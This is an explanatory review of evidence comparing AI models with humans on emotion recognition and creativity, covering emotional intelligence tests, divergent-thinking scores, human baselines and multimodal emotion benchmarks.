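# Emotion recognition and creativity in AI and humans: the evidence, the gaps and what they imply for capability forecasts

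## Emotion recognition, creativity and the human baseline

Emotion recognition, also called affect recognition, means assigning an emotion to a person based on their face, voice, words, behaviour or situation. Creativity means producing things that are new and fit their purpose. Many people long expected both abilities to be hard to automate. Researchers now compare AI systems with people on both, and forecasters use the results to predict what AI will be able to do.

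Results on emotion recognition in AI can look contradictory. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The models, tested in December 2024 and January 2025, averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. Almost two years later, in *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven multimodal models, which take in images, sound or video as well as text, on 2,000 video clips. Most of the clips had the face obscured or the sound or picture removed. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, reached an F1 score of 46.61. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right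 with the share of true cases it finds.

Both results can be true because the two studies measured different abilities, and only one compared models with people. Jia and colleagues give no human score for their clips, so it is unclear whether people would do any better. Three of the seven models they tested were also small, cheap versions of larger OpenAI models.

### Three tasks with one name

In one question from a test that Schlegel and colleagues used, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Because Alfonso is fictional, there is no real feeling to check the answer against. The psychologists who wrote the test took the right answers from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person judges an event. Here the theory points to relief.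 A real employee might miss the supervisor, but "sadness" would still count as wrong. The question tests knowledge of what people usually feel in a described situation, and LLMs train on text that is full of such knowledge, including novels, advice columns and ordinary conversation.

Perceived emotion is the emotion that onlookers attribute to a person. Researchers show several people a face, a voice recording or a video and usually treat the majority's answer as the correct label. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* that perception of emotion is subjective, so reliable labels require several annotators, which raises the cost and keeps good datasets small. A model scores a point when it agrees with the onlookers, even if they misread the person or, in a film clip, the actor did not feel the emotion.

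Felt emotion is the emotion a person actually has, and usually only that person can report it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring how well others can recover it. They collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States, who marked the emotions in their own posts. Other people then labelled the same posts. Those who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an F1 score of 32, and those who differed from the author on at least two of these reached 28. Five LLMs of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than both groups but still badly, with a score of 40.

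Even this study did not measure felt emotion, because the authors marked what they believed each post expressed, and a miserable person can write a cheerful post. Self-report gives researchers their most direct access to feeling, but as *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* points out, it depends on people being aware of an emotion and willing to report it.

The term "emotion recognition" also covers predicting how a viewer will react to a painting or a landscape, one of five sub-tasks that Zhang and colleagues list in research on images, sound and video. The picture may not have anybody in it, so the task is closer to the Alfonso question than to reading a face. The claim that AI recognises emotion better than people do therefore means different things depending on which of these tasks the researchers set. A model could answer every question about Alfonso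 correctly and still fail to notice that someone on a video call is holding back tears.

### Emotion categories and scales

Researchers also have to decide what form an answer may take. Many use a short list of categories, and the best known is the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Jia and colleagues used these six plus "neutral". Li and colleagues used 27 emotions plus "neutral" and let people choose all that applied, saying that there is no universally agreed set of basic emotions. Specialised work uses finer categories. For example, the study *More than just smiling* covers 22 positive emotions alone.

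The number of options affects the score. Random guessing among seven equally common categories would be right about 14% of the time. An F1 score of 46.61 on such a list is poor but far above guessing. On a question with five options, like the one about Alfonso, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Emotions can also be rated on two scales instead of sorted into categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to highly activated. Sadness is unpleasant and usually low in arousal, while contentment is pleasant and also low in arousal. The scales capture degrees, which a list of names cannot, but they lose some distinctions that matter in ordinary life. For example, fear and anger get similar ratings because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

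An emotion recognition system can measure valence (how pleasant an emotion is) well and arousal (how intense it is) badly. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared the output of FaceReader, a program that infers emotion from facial movements, with participants' reports of what they felt. FaceReader's valence scores correlated with the participants' own in both groups studied (0.46 and 0.87), but its arousal scores showed no significant correlation in either group.

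These choices also make scores hard to compare across studies. Zhang and colleagues note that datasets collected in different settings often follow incompatible emotion theories.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists commonly define creativity by novelty and appropriateness, meaning that an idea must be new and suit its purpose. In a standard exercise, the Alternate Uses Task, test-takers suggest unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Building a house with it is appropriate but not new. Using it as a paperweight, an example that Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) give in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, is less expected and still works. A word picked at random from a dictionary would be more novel than either, but it would not be appropriate.

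That last case is a problem for testing AI. Many studies use the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which the test-taker lists ten nouns as unrelated as possible and a computer scores how far apart their meanings are. The DAT measures divergent thinking, the production of many different ideas from one starting point. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and scored these lists the same way as the models' answers. No family of LLMs beat the random lists at any setting.

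The test still has some value for people, since their DAT scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests. A person has to search for ten distant words, while a random draw requires no search. Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word to which every answer must relate, which brings appropriateness back into the score. Their result depends partly on the scoring method. They replaced the method used in earlier DAT studies because it can inflate the scores of lists that contain rare words.

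The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, sorted creativity by how new ideas come about, and named three kinds.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A physicist who compares an atom to a solar system is doing this.
- Exploratory creativity stays inside an established style and finds something there that nobody had found. A composer who writes a new fugue by the rules of Bach's time is an example.
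- Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can think what they could not think before. Chemists used to picture carbon compounds as open chains until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that benzene is a ring.

Boden explained the last kind more fully in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). On this account, the deepest creativity produces an idea that the thinker could reach only by altering their existing style. Boden believed that AI could model all three kinds, but considered whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer.

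The three kinds of creativity are not equally easy to test. Tests that ask for word lists or unusual uses for a brick mostly require combination. Judges can assess exploration by asking whether a piece is a good example of its style. Transformation is much harder to score, because a marking scheme written in advance will tend to reflect the old rules. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran into a related difficulty with the creativity scale in its AI Capability Indicators, for which they found no comprehensive benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems). The scale is based first on whether an output is valuable, then novel, then surprising, and at higher levels also on whether the system shows intention and assesses its own work. The researchers judged that LLMs seemed unable to produce work that transforms human thought, but they based this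 on systems of the ChatGPT-4o generation, so the judgement is now dated.

### Which humans?

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same task as the AI system, and the gap is the difference between the two scores. The choice of group can change the size of the gap and whether people or the AI system score higher.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on the DAT. GPT-4, at its most random setting, averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. Several later models also beat the human average. But the top half of the people averaged higher than any model tested, and those models were released between January 2023 and June 2025.

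A model can beat 72% of people and still score just below the average of the upper half, because that average sits roughly three quarters of the way up the ranking. The top groups also have an advantage because the researchers picked them by their scores on this same test, so they include some people who happened to score higher than they usually would.

GPT-4's lead on the DAT is modest compared with the variation among people. Zhuo and colleagues pooled DAT results from 26,585 people in 159 countries and found an average of 80.86 with a standard deviation of 6.58, so about two thirds of people would normally score within 6.58 points of the average. GPT-4's best average is less than one standard deviation above that, though the two studies may differ in details of scoring. Neither sample represents professional writers or designers. Professionals show their skill in finished work made over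 weeks or months, and a list of ten nouns barely measures it. Comparing AI with professionals requires a separate study, such as the one that matched GPT-4 against the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron.

Much of the research relies on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and their scores are an unreliable baseline for human performance. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who were native speakers of English got 69.0% right, and those who also described themselves as experts in English got 68.5%. Local students, for whom English was a second language, got 80.8%. Whether a model that scored 75% on this task counted as better than humans would depend on whom the researchers had hired.

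The human baseline also depends on how people's answers are combined. In *SEER* (2025), three crowdworkers marked the evidence of emotion in each piece of text. Many LLMs did better than the average worker, but only Qwen3-32B beat the "best" human score, and only slightly and on one of the two tasks. That score used whichever of the three answers was closest to the official one for each item, so it is a demanding standard that no single worker may have reached. The average is too easy a standard because careless workers pull it down.

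Official answers are not a human baseline either. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions sampled from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive remarks, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that matched every official answer on that task would have a superhuman score but would answer differently from most people. Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" when it matches human accuracy and "human-like" when its errors, doubts and disagreements also resemble those of people.

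### What makes a comparison fair

Humans and models should get the same items, instructions and scoring, with similar time and effort, and the items should not appear in the model's training data. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue for matched items and trials in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They add that researchers should allow for human limits such as tiredness and fallible memory, unless those limits are the subject of the study.

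Effort is the test condition that studies most easily neglect. Li and colleagues paid each onlooker $2 to label between five and ten posts in eight to ten minutes, which left a minute or two to read each post and consider 28 categories. Unlike an LLM, a person may get bored or hurry to the next job. People who know they are being tested, or who care about the result, might do better.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues gave people and models the same task and scored them in the same way, which is better practice than in much of the field. But identical instructions do not guarantee a fair comparison. The model's score of 85.6 came from the best of three settings. Researchers who try several settings or prompts and report the best result have in effect given the model several attempts and each person one.

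Leaked test material can distort the result more seriously. Complete question lists for three of the five emotional intelligence tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. The human scores came from earlier validation studies, one of which tested 112 Australian undergraduates, so people and models did not take the tests under the same conditions.

Readers can judge a human baseline only if researchers report how they obtained it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends stating how many people answered each item, what training and guidelines they had, and how the researchers combined their answers. It also recommends publishing the individual answers so that others can recalculate the human score. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark's makers report a human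 score and explain how they obtained it, and Jia and colleagues' benchmark would earn no marks.

Flaws in a comparison between AI and humans can bias the result in either direction. Leaked questions and hurried crowdworkers overstate the model's ability relative to people. Testing only small or old models, or using a poor prompt, makes AI look weaker than it is.

Even a fair comparison measures the gap on only one date. To tell whether the gaps in emotion recognition and creativity are closing, researchers need to use the same task and the same kind of people at both dates. If they replace average volunteers with professionals in between, the measured gap can widen while the models improve. To use the gaps in capability forecasts, which are dated or probabilistic predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, researchers also need a test that resembles the work being forecast.

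## Emotional intelligence tests taken by AI models

Psychologists use emotional intelligence tests to measure how well people recognise, understand and manage emotions. The tests have right and wrong answers, and large groups of people have already taken them, so researchers can give the same questions to an AI model and compare scores. Schlegel and colleagues gave five of these tests to six LLMs, which averaged 81%, compared with a human average of 56%.

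The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each took every test ten times, always in a new conversation. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest, averaging 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 76%.

### The five tests

All five tests consist of written situations with a fixed list of answers.

- In the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), which includes the question about Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor, test-takers mostly choose the emotion that a person would feel.
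- In the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), they read a story of 100 to 140 words and choose the pair of emotions that the main character feels.
- In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), they choose the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation. Experts decided the right answers.
- The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) is set in the workplace. In its Regulation part, test-takers choose how they would think about an upsetting event. In its Management part, they choose how they would deal with somebody else's emotion.

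The table gives average scores in percent. The original samples are the people whose scores the tests' makers published. Schlegel and colleagues recruited the newer sample online for another part of their study, and this group took shortened versions of the STEM and STEU. The last column gives the average score expected from random guessing.

| Test | Six LLMs | Original human sample | Newer human sample | Guessing |
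|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 78 | 60 | 63 | 20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85 | 67 | 68 | 20 |
| STEM | 78 | 52 | 69 | 25 |
| GECo Regulation | 86 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| GECo Management | 75 | 45 | 54 | 20 |

The models outscored the original human samples on all five tests. They led by 18 points on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, where test-takers name an emotion, and by 26 to 30 points on the other three, where test-takers choose how to handle one.

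A GECo Regulation question that Schlegel and colleagues print shows what the models had to do. You have finished a very important project, and your boss is unhappy that you neglected your other work. You are irritated, and you choose two of four thoughts:

- you should have organised yourself better and worked on everything at once
- bosses are never fully satisfied, and you have to accept that
- the client was very happy with the project
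- your boss is always unfair, and you should consider quitting if it goes on

The answer key follows research that classes some ways of thinking about a bad event, such as acceptance and turning to something positive, as helpful, and others, such as blaming oneself or others, as harmful. Choosing acceptance and the client's praise therefore earns a full point. One helpful and one harmful thought earn half a point, and two harmful thoughts earn nothing.

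Of the six possible pairs of answers, four earn half a point, so random choices would average 50%. The human average of 56% is only slightly higher, but it can understate what people know about handling irritation. The instructions for both GECo parts are to choose what one would actually think or do, so people who would blame themselves lose marks for saying so. The models have no boss of their own to react to, and Schlegel and colleagues say the models were told to choose the correct option. Part of the gap on these two tests may therefore come from the difference between what people know and what they do.

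### How far to trust the 25-point gap

The original samples were mostly students. Two hundred Australian undergraduates took the STEU, some of whom also took the STEM, and 149 students and university staff took the GECo. Only GEMOK-Blends used online workers, 180 of them. The newer sample of 467 adults in the United States and Britain averaged 62% on the original tests, which cuts the models' lead to 19 points. On the STEM the lead falls from 26 points to 9, although some of that change may come from the shorter test, with 18 questions instead of 44.

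An average also hides the people who are good at the task. On GEMOK-Blends, a person one standard deviation above the original human average would score 85%, the same as the models. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six does at least that well. Schlegel and colleagues did not test therapists, mediators or others who handle emotions for a living.

The scores give some evidence against the objection that the models did well because the test questions were in their training data. The STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends have public question lists, while the GECo Regulation questions are protected by copyright. The models scored highest on GECo Regulation, and their lead over humans was larger on both GECo parts than on any of the three public tests. This evidence is not conclusive, because copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

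Errors in the answer keys could also affect the scores. The six models tended to get the same questions wrong, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This may be because they learned from similar text, or because some of the official answers are doubtful. People and models agreed less about which questions were hard (a correlation of 0.46 across 105 questions). Schlegel and colleagues also warn that answers that are right in Australia and Switzerland, where the tests come from, may be wrong in other cultures.

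The most important limit is that no model had to detect an emotion. The full GECo has four parts, and one of the two that Schlegel and colleagues left out tests recognition of emotion from nonverbal cues. The written tests describe the relevant cues for the test-taker. One GEMOK-Blends story follows Rachel at a concert, where her heart beats faster and she closes her eyes as the singer begins her favourite song. A friend standing next to Rachel would have to see her closed eyes in the dark and could not know her heart rate. The study is good evidence that LLMs of late 2024 knew more about emotions than the average person could show on a written test, but it provides little evidence about whether they could read a face.

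### Questions written by ChatGPT-4

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, producing 105 scenarios. The researchers told the model which of its earlier answers were wrong, then asked it for new questions and an answer key. They adjusted the prompts until the questions had the right format.

The model might have just reworded the original scenarios, so 434 people rated how similar the new ones were to them. They rated 13 of the 105 new scenarios at least 5 out of 7 for similarity to an original. In one of these, Susan is anxious about flying and has an upcoming trip, while in the original, Martina has a phobia of flying and must fly to take up a contract. Most of the rest resembled the originals only loosely.

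The newer sample of 467 people then took both the old and the new versions, with about 90 to 100 people per test. They did not know that an AI model had written any of the questions. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, close enough for the researchers to call the two equally difficult.

That equality holds only for the five tests pooled together. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was much too easy, with people scoring 93% against 69% on the original. People scored much lower on its version of GEMOK-Blends than on the original, 47% against 68%. Scores were about equal only on the STEU. The low GEMOK-Blends score is hard to interpret because ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key, so the questions may have been difficult or the key may have been wrong.

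The two sets were similar on other qualities. People rated the new questions slightly more realistic than the originals (80.8 versus 79.6 out of 100) and about as clear. They found the new situations slightly less varied, sorting them into 6.4 groups on average, compared with 6.9 for the originals.

People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on its new version, with an average correlation of 0.46. It is a coincidence that this matches the correlation between people and models above. A correlation of 0.46 would be low for two versions of a reliable test, but these tests are noisy. Four of the five originals scored below 0.6 on internal consistency, which measures how much people who do well on some of a test's questions also do well on the others. Two noisy tests cannot be expected to correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing.

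Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft a test but cannot replace the trials that weed out bad questions. The drafting also bears on the first part of the study, because a model that had only memorised the published answers could not have written usable new questions. ChatGPT-4 therefore had some general knowledge of how emotions work.

### Reading eyes

Tests that use pictures come closer to emotion recognition in the everyday sense. In the best-known one, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each, they choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

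*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) gave this test to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 people, and GPT-4o scored higher. The model might have seen the answers in training, because the photographs came from magazines and the test has been in use since 2001. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a newer version, which has colour photographs of people of several races and was published in April 2024, six months after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o again scored higher than the human group, this time of 400 people.

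The researchers also turned the photographs upside down. People's accuracy on the original test fell by about 15%, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half. On the newer test, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing, which requires making the same mistakes repeatedly. For example, it regularly labelled threatening upside-down faces as scared, the mistake that people were least likely to make. The model was also more accurate on White faces than on others, while the human group showed no such difference.

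*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared GPT-4o with much larger samples of people. On the original eye test, 17,680 people averaged 71%, and on the multiracial version, 9,295 people averaged 62%. GPT-4o beat the average person on both, but the pooled answers of a crowd beat GPT-4o. The model's consistency helps explain why. Different people make different mistakes, so pooling their answers cancels many of them out. Pooling repeated answers from one model helps much less if it keeps making the same mistake.

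The eye tests also have weaknesses. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* notes that scores on the original are strongly related to vocabulary. Test-takers must know the difference between words such as "concerned" and "panicked", which gives LLMs an obvious advantage. The test is also often unreliable. In a review covering 132 studies that measured its internal consistency, 57.9% of the estimates fell below 0.70, a common minimum.

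Scoring methods can also hide ability. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that judging models by the text they write underrates them on fine-grained facial emotion, enough to put them below the level of agreement among experts when they would otherwise be above it.

### Gestures and voices

A test-taker watching film clips can use the face, voice, words and setting together, so a good score does not show which of these an AI model can read. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) tested body movement and tone of voice separately, using 36 silent videos of actors filmed from the neck down and 42 recordings of actors speaking meaningless sentences. Three of Google's Gemini models judged each clip 20 times in early 2025, and the researchers compared them with people from the studies that had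 validated the clips.

On gestures, people got 77% right and the best model, Gemini Pro 2, got 71%. On voices, people got 45% and Gemini Pro 2 got 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers used the randomness setting at which Gemini Pro 2 did best on voices, which may have raised its score slightly.

The differences between models and people are larger when positive and negative emotions are scored separately. On positive gestures, such as those of an excited or joking person, Gemini Pro 2 scored 85% and people scored 76%. On negative ones, it scored 59% and people scored 77%. None of the three models ever recognised "hurt" from gestures, and the oldest sometimes labelled it "happy". Piterman and colleagues suspect that the main cause of this weakness on negative emotions is training models to give agreeable answers, but they did not test this. A model with this weakness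 could match people on average and still be a poor choice for noticing distress.

Actors often perform emotions at high intensity, and real people may show much less. This limits the short Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, which *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others’ Feelings?* describes. Test-takers watch 42 clips of actors and choose among 14 emotions for each. The clips last one to three seconds and have sound but no meaningful words. People averaged 55% and 58% correct in two of the paper's studies, and guessing would average about 7%. Neither Schlegel and colleagues nor Piterman and colleagues gave this test to a model, although it would show more directly than any of the written tests whether AI beats people at recognising emotion.

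### Writing supportive messages

Other researchers don't give AI models tests, but ask people to judge what the models write to someone who is upset. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared AI replies with human replies. Participants preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when trained crisis responders had written the human replies.

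The people judging those replies were onlookers, and someone in distress might feel differently. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies, run with Durham University, on 1,233 participants and everyday problems such as being passed over for promotion. Participants did not know whether a person or an AI model had written the message, though many guessed correctly.

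For anger and fear, participants found messages from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more supportive than human ones. For sadness, AI and human messages worked equally well. Adding or removing phrases that acknowledged the person's feelings made no difference. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a practical next step, made both AI and human messages more helpful. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of this research, reports modest samples of 196 participants for the experiment on acknowledging feelings and 188 for the one on suggestions.

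People do not necessarily choose the replies they rate highest. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies with 691 people at Penn State and online. In the first three, participants imagined a situation, such as a father's sudden death, and chose whether to read a reply by a person or ChatGPT-4o. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. They knew who had written each reply, so these ratings were not blind.

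Participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. In the first two studies, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, the AI replies led by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. The lead shrank to about 0.2 points when Wenger and colleagues used human replies selected for their quality, some of them written by crisis responders. Much of the AI advantage therefore depended on how good the human writers were.

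The ratings may also be biased in AI's favor, because participants saw an AI reply only after choosing one. People who expected to dislike AI replies chose them less often, so they gave fewer of the ratings. On the other hand, participants could see the AI label, which may have lowered the ratings. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that in nine studies of 6,282 people by Anat Perry and colleagues, participants found AI-written replies less empathetic when told that AI had written them.

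None of this measures emotion recognition, because a supportive reply can succeed even if its writer has misread the person. For example, "That sounds really hard, and it makes sense that you feel this way" suits someone who is sad, frightened or ashamed. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, argue that LLMs do well because they have learned a popular formula, built from tactics such as validating feelings and paraphrasing what the person said. If the formula works for almost everyone, a model needs to recognise little about how a particular person feels to use it.

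The experiments also require little emotion recognition, because participants who imagined a father's death or wrote about their own bad week had already put the situation into words. Outside the laboratory, the hard part is often noticing that a colleague who says "I'm fine" is not fine, after which a clumsy reply may be enough. Some people who are good at noticing still say the wrong thing.

Not all newer models write in a way that experts find empathetic. In *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, published in June 2026, psychiatrists rated advice from eight LLMs. They judged 54% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's replies highly empathetic, but only 15% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of those from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such large differences between models of similar age suggest that warmth depends heavily on how a company trains its model, and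 that a model's warmth score is a poor guide to how well it would recognize emotion in a face or voice.

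## Benchmarks for emotion in faces, voices and video

The eye, gesture and voice tests contain a few dozen items each. Engineers need far more material to train and test emotion recognition systems, so they label the emotions in thousands of recordings and set some aside as a benchmark. The model has to work from a face, a voice or a whole scene, which is closer to everyday emotion recognition than a written question is. Recent models mostly score between 25 and 70 out of 100 on these benchmarks, and it is often unclear what a person would score.

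### How a benchmark is made

The recordings in these benchmarks can be acted or natural. In RAVDESS, an acted set, performers speak fixed, neutral sentences in different emotional tones. A typical line in sets like this is "It's eleven o'clock". Each file's name includes the emotion, so the label records what the actor was trying to express. IEMOCAP also uses actors, but they talk in pairs, and both their words and their voices convey emotion. MSP-Podcast contains speech from real podcasts, whose speakers were not performing an emotion for researchers.

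Several people then label each clip in sets like IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) gives an average of 6.9 crowdworkers per clip for MSP-Podcast. The most common answer usually becomes the label, but annotators reached no agreed label for 19.4% of the samples in MSP-Podcast and 25% of those in IEMOCAP, according to *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022). If researchers drop these clips, the test becomes easier than real life, where people often give ambiguous signals.

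Researchers measure how much annotators agree with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The same 2022 paper gives a kappa of 0.48 for IEMOCAP and 0.23 for MSP-Podcast. If chance agreement were 20% in both sets, two annotators would agree on about 58% of the acted IEMOCAP clips and 38% of the podcast clips. People label natural speech much less consistently than acted speech, so a system that does well on actors may do much worse on natural speech.

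Finally, the researchers give the model each clip, usually with a list of emotions to choose from, and calculate its accuracy or F1 score. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one emotion is very common. If 80 of 100 clips are neutral and the rest are angry, sad or happy, a model that always answers "neutral" is 80% accurate but never identifies any of the other three emotions. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores for each emotion. This model would score 89 out of 100 for neutral and 0 for the other three, an average of 22.

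AI models now also help to write the labels. Of the 12 evaluation benchmarks listed by Zhang and colleagues, people labelled five on their own, people led with help from models on three, and models led with help from people on four. If a model drafts the labels, other models with similar tendencies may match them more easily.

### The human ceiling

Because people disagree about emotions, a person should not be expected to score 100% on these benchmarks. In a hypothetical test, five people label 100 clips, and each clip gets the majority's label. A sixth person matches those labels on 70 clips, and a model matches them on 65. The model is 35 points below a perfect score but only 5 points below the person.

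The 70% is called the human ceiling, but a model can exceed it because each label pools several people's judgements. A model that predicts the typical answer well can match the label more often than one person does. A model that scored 75% here would be better than one person at predicting what most people think.

It matters that the sixth person did not help choose the labels. When three people label a clip, a majority label requires at least two of them to agree, so on average the three match their own majority labels at least 67% of the time, even if they label carelessly.

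*Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports scores for individual annotators, which is unusual. Its three annotators sorted speech into angry, calm and panicked, with accuracies of 87.8%, 90.5% and 90.4% and a kappa of 0.86. These scores may be inflated if the same three people set the labels. The 87.8% is also doubtful, because it is lower than the first annotator's accuracy on each of the three emotions. Still, a model that scored 85% on this task would be only 3 to 6 points behind a person. Human accuracy would probably be much lower with more emotions or natural speech.

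The labels can also be wrong, which makes models look worse than they are. *MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 10,344 pictures from two large older datasets of the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers. The original annotators had seen one suggested emotion per picture and said whether they felt it. For the new labels, 20 people per picture could choose any of eight emotions. The most popular choice matched the old label for only 48.49% of the pictures. When other participants compared the two labels on a sample of pictures where they differed, 57% preferred the new label and 30% the old one.

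The older datasets are probably not as bad as that 48.49% suggests, because the researchers chose about half of the pictures from those where at least one AI model disagreed with the old label. Even with better labels, though, viewers still disagreed with each other. For more than half of the pictures, no emotion got votes from more than 10 of the 20 people.

### Results on video clips

The video benchmarks below set no human score beside the models' results, so their gaps to human performance are unknown.

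*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests open-vocabulary recognition, in which models name emotions in their own words. It uses 332 clips from Chinese television dramas, films and interviews, averaging 3.9 seconds. Clips have about three labels each, and one is labelled "suspicious, angry, dissatisfied, questioning". An LLM groups synonyms before scoring, so "furious" counts as "angry". Assuming those four labels are not synonyms, a model that answered "furious, sad" for that clip would get one of its two answers right and find one of the four labels. It would score 33 out of 100 on the paper's version of F1.

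Han and colleagues combined several models. One described the emotional cues in the picture and another described those in the sound. A third read these descriptions together with the subtitles and named the emotions. The scores were:

- 54.8 with text alone
- 55.6 with video alone
- 47.2 with sound alone
- 61.0 with all three

Two of these numbers are uncertain, because the paper's results table has 55.0 for text and 57.6 for video. By the table's figures, adding only text or only sound to the video did not help, but using all three did. Sound may have done badly partly because 20 clips had none and because the model that processed it, Qwen2-Audio-7B, was small. In a later experiment, the best of 35 combinations of model and prompt reached 69.5. The newest of the study's 19 models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025.

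Jia and colleagues divided the 2,000 clips of their benchmark, MIME, into seven groups. The clips in one group are complete, and those in the others lack facial detail, facial structure, the entire image, the sound, or the sound together with part of the face. No model reached an overall F1 score of 50.

Models scored low even on complete clips, so missing information does not mainly explain the low scores. On these clips, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0, scored 48.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 44.8. Gemini scored higher, 51.3, on clips without sound. GPT-5 mini scored 24.1 on complete clips and 48.8 on clips without a picture. The groups contain different clips, so some groups may be harder than others. Sound seemed to matter when the face was unclear, since Gemini scored 49.8 on clips that lacked only facial detail and 37.3 on clips that also lacked sound.

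Some emotions were much harder to recognise than others. Gemini recognised 68% of the neutral clips but only 21% of the disgusted ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus recognised 8% of the disgusted ones.

Jia and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-Plus grade how well each model explained its answers. Qwen3.5-Plus was one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own explanations too, and its overall mark of 5.60 out of 10 was the highest, just ahead of Gemini's 5.59. Three experts graded 173 of the explanations, and their marks had a correlation of 0.94 with Qwen3.5-Plus's. This supports the grading method, but it does not show how well the experts would have recognised the emotions themselves.

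*From Surface to Depth* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced CogEmo-Bench, which contains roughly 1,000 clips. AI models drafted the emotion labels and explanations, 300 trained volunteers compared them with the clips, and experts reviewed the corrections. The table gives results in percent for some of the models tested.

| Model | Received sound? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogEmo-MoE (specialised) | Yes | 71.4 | 57.2 |
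| Qwen3-Omni | Yes | 63.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 59.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 57.0 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 51.6 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | No | 46.8 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 46.3 | 36.9 |

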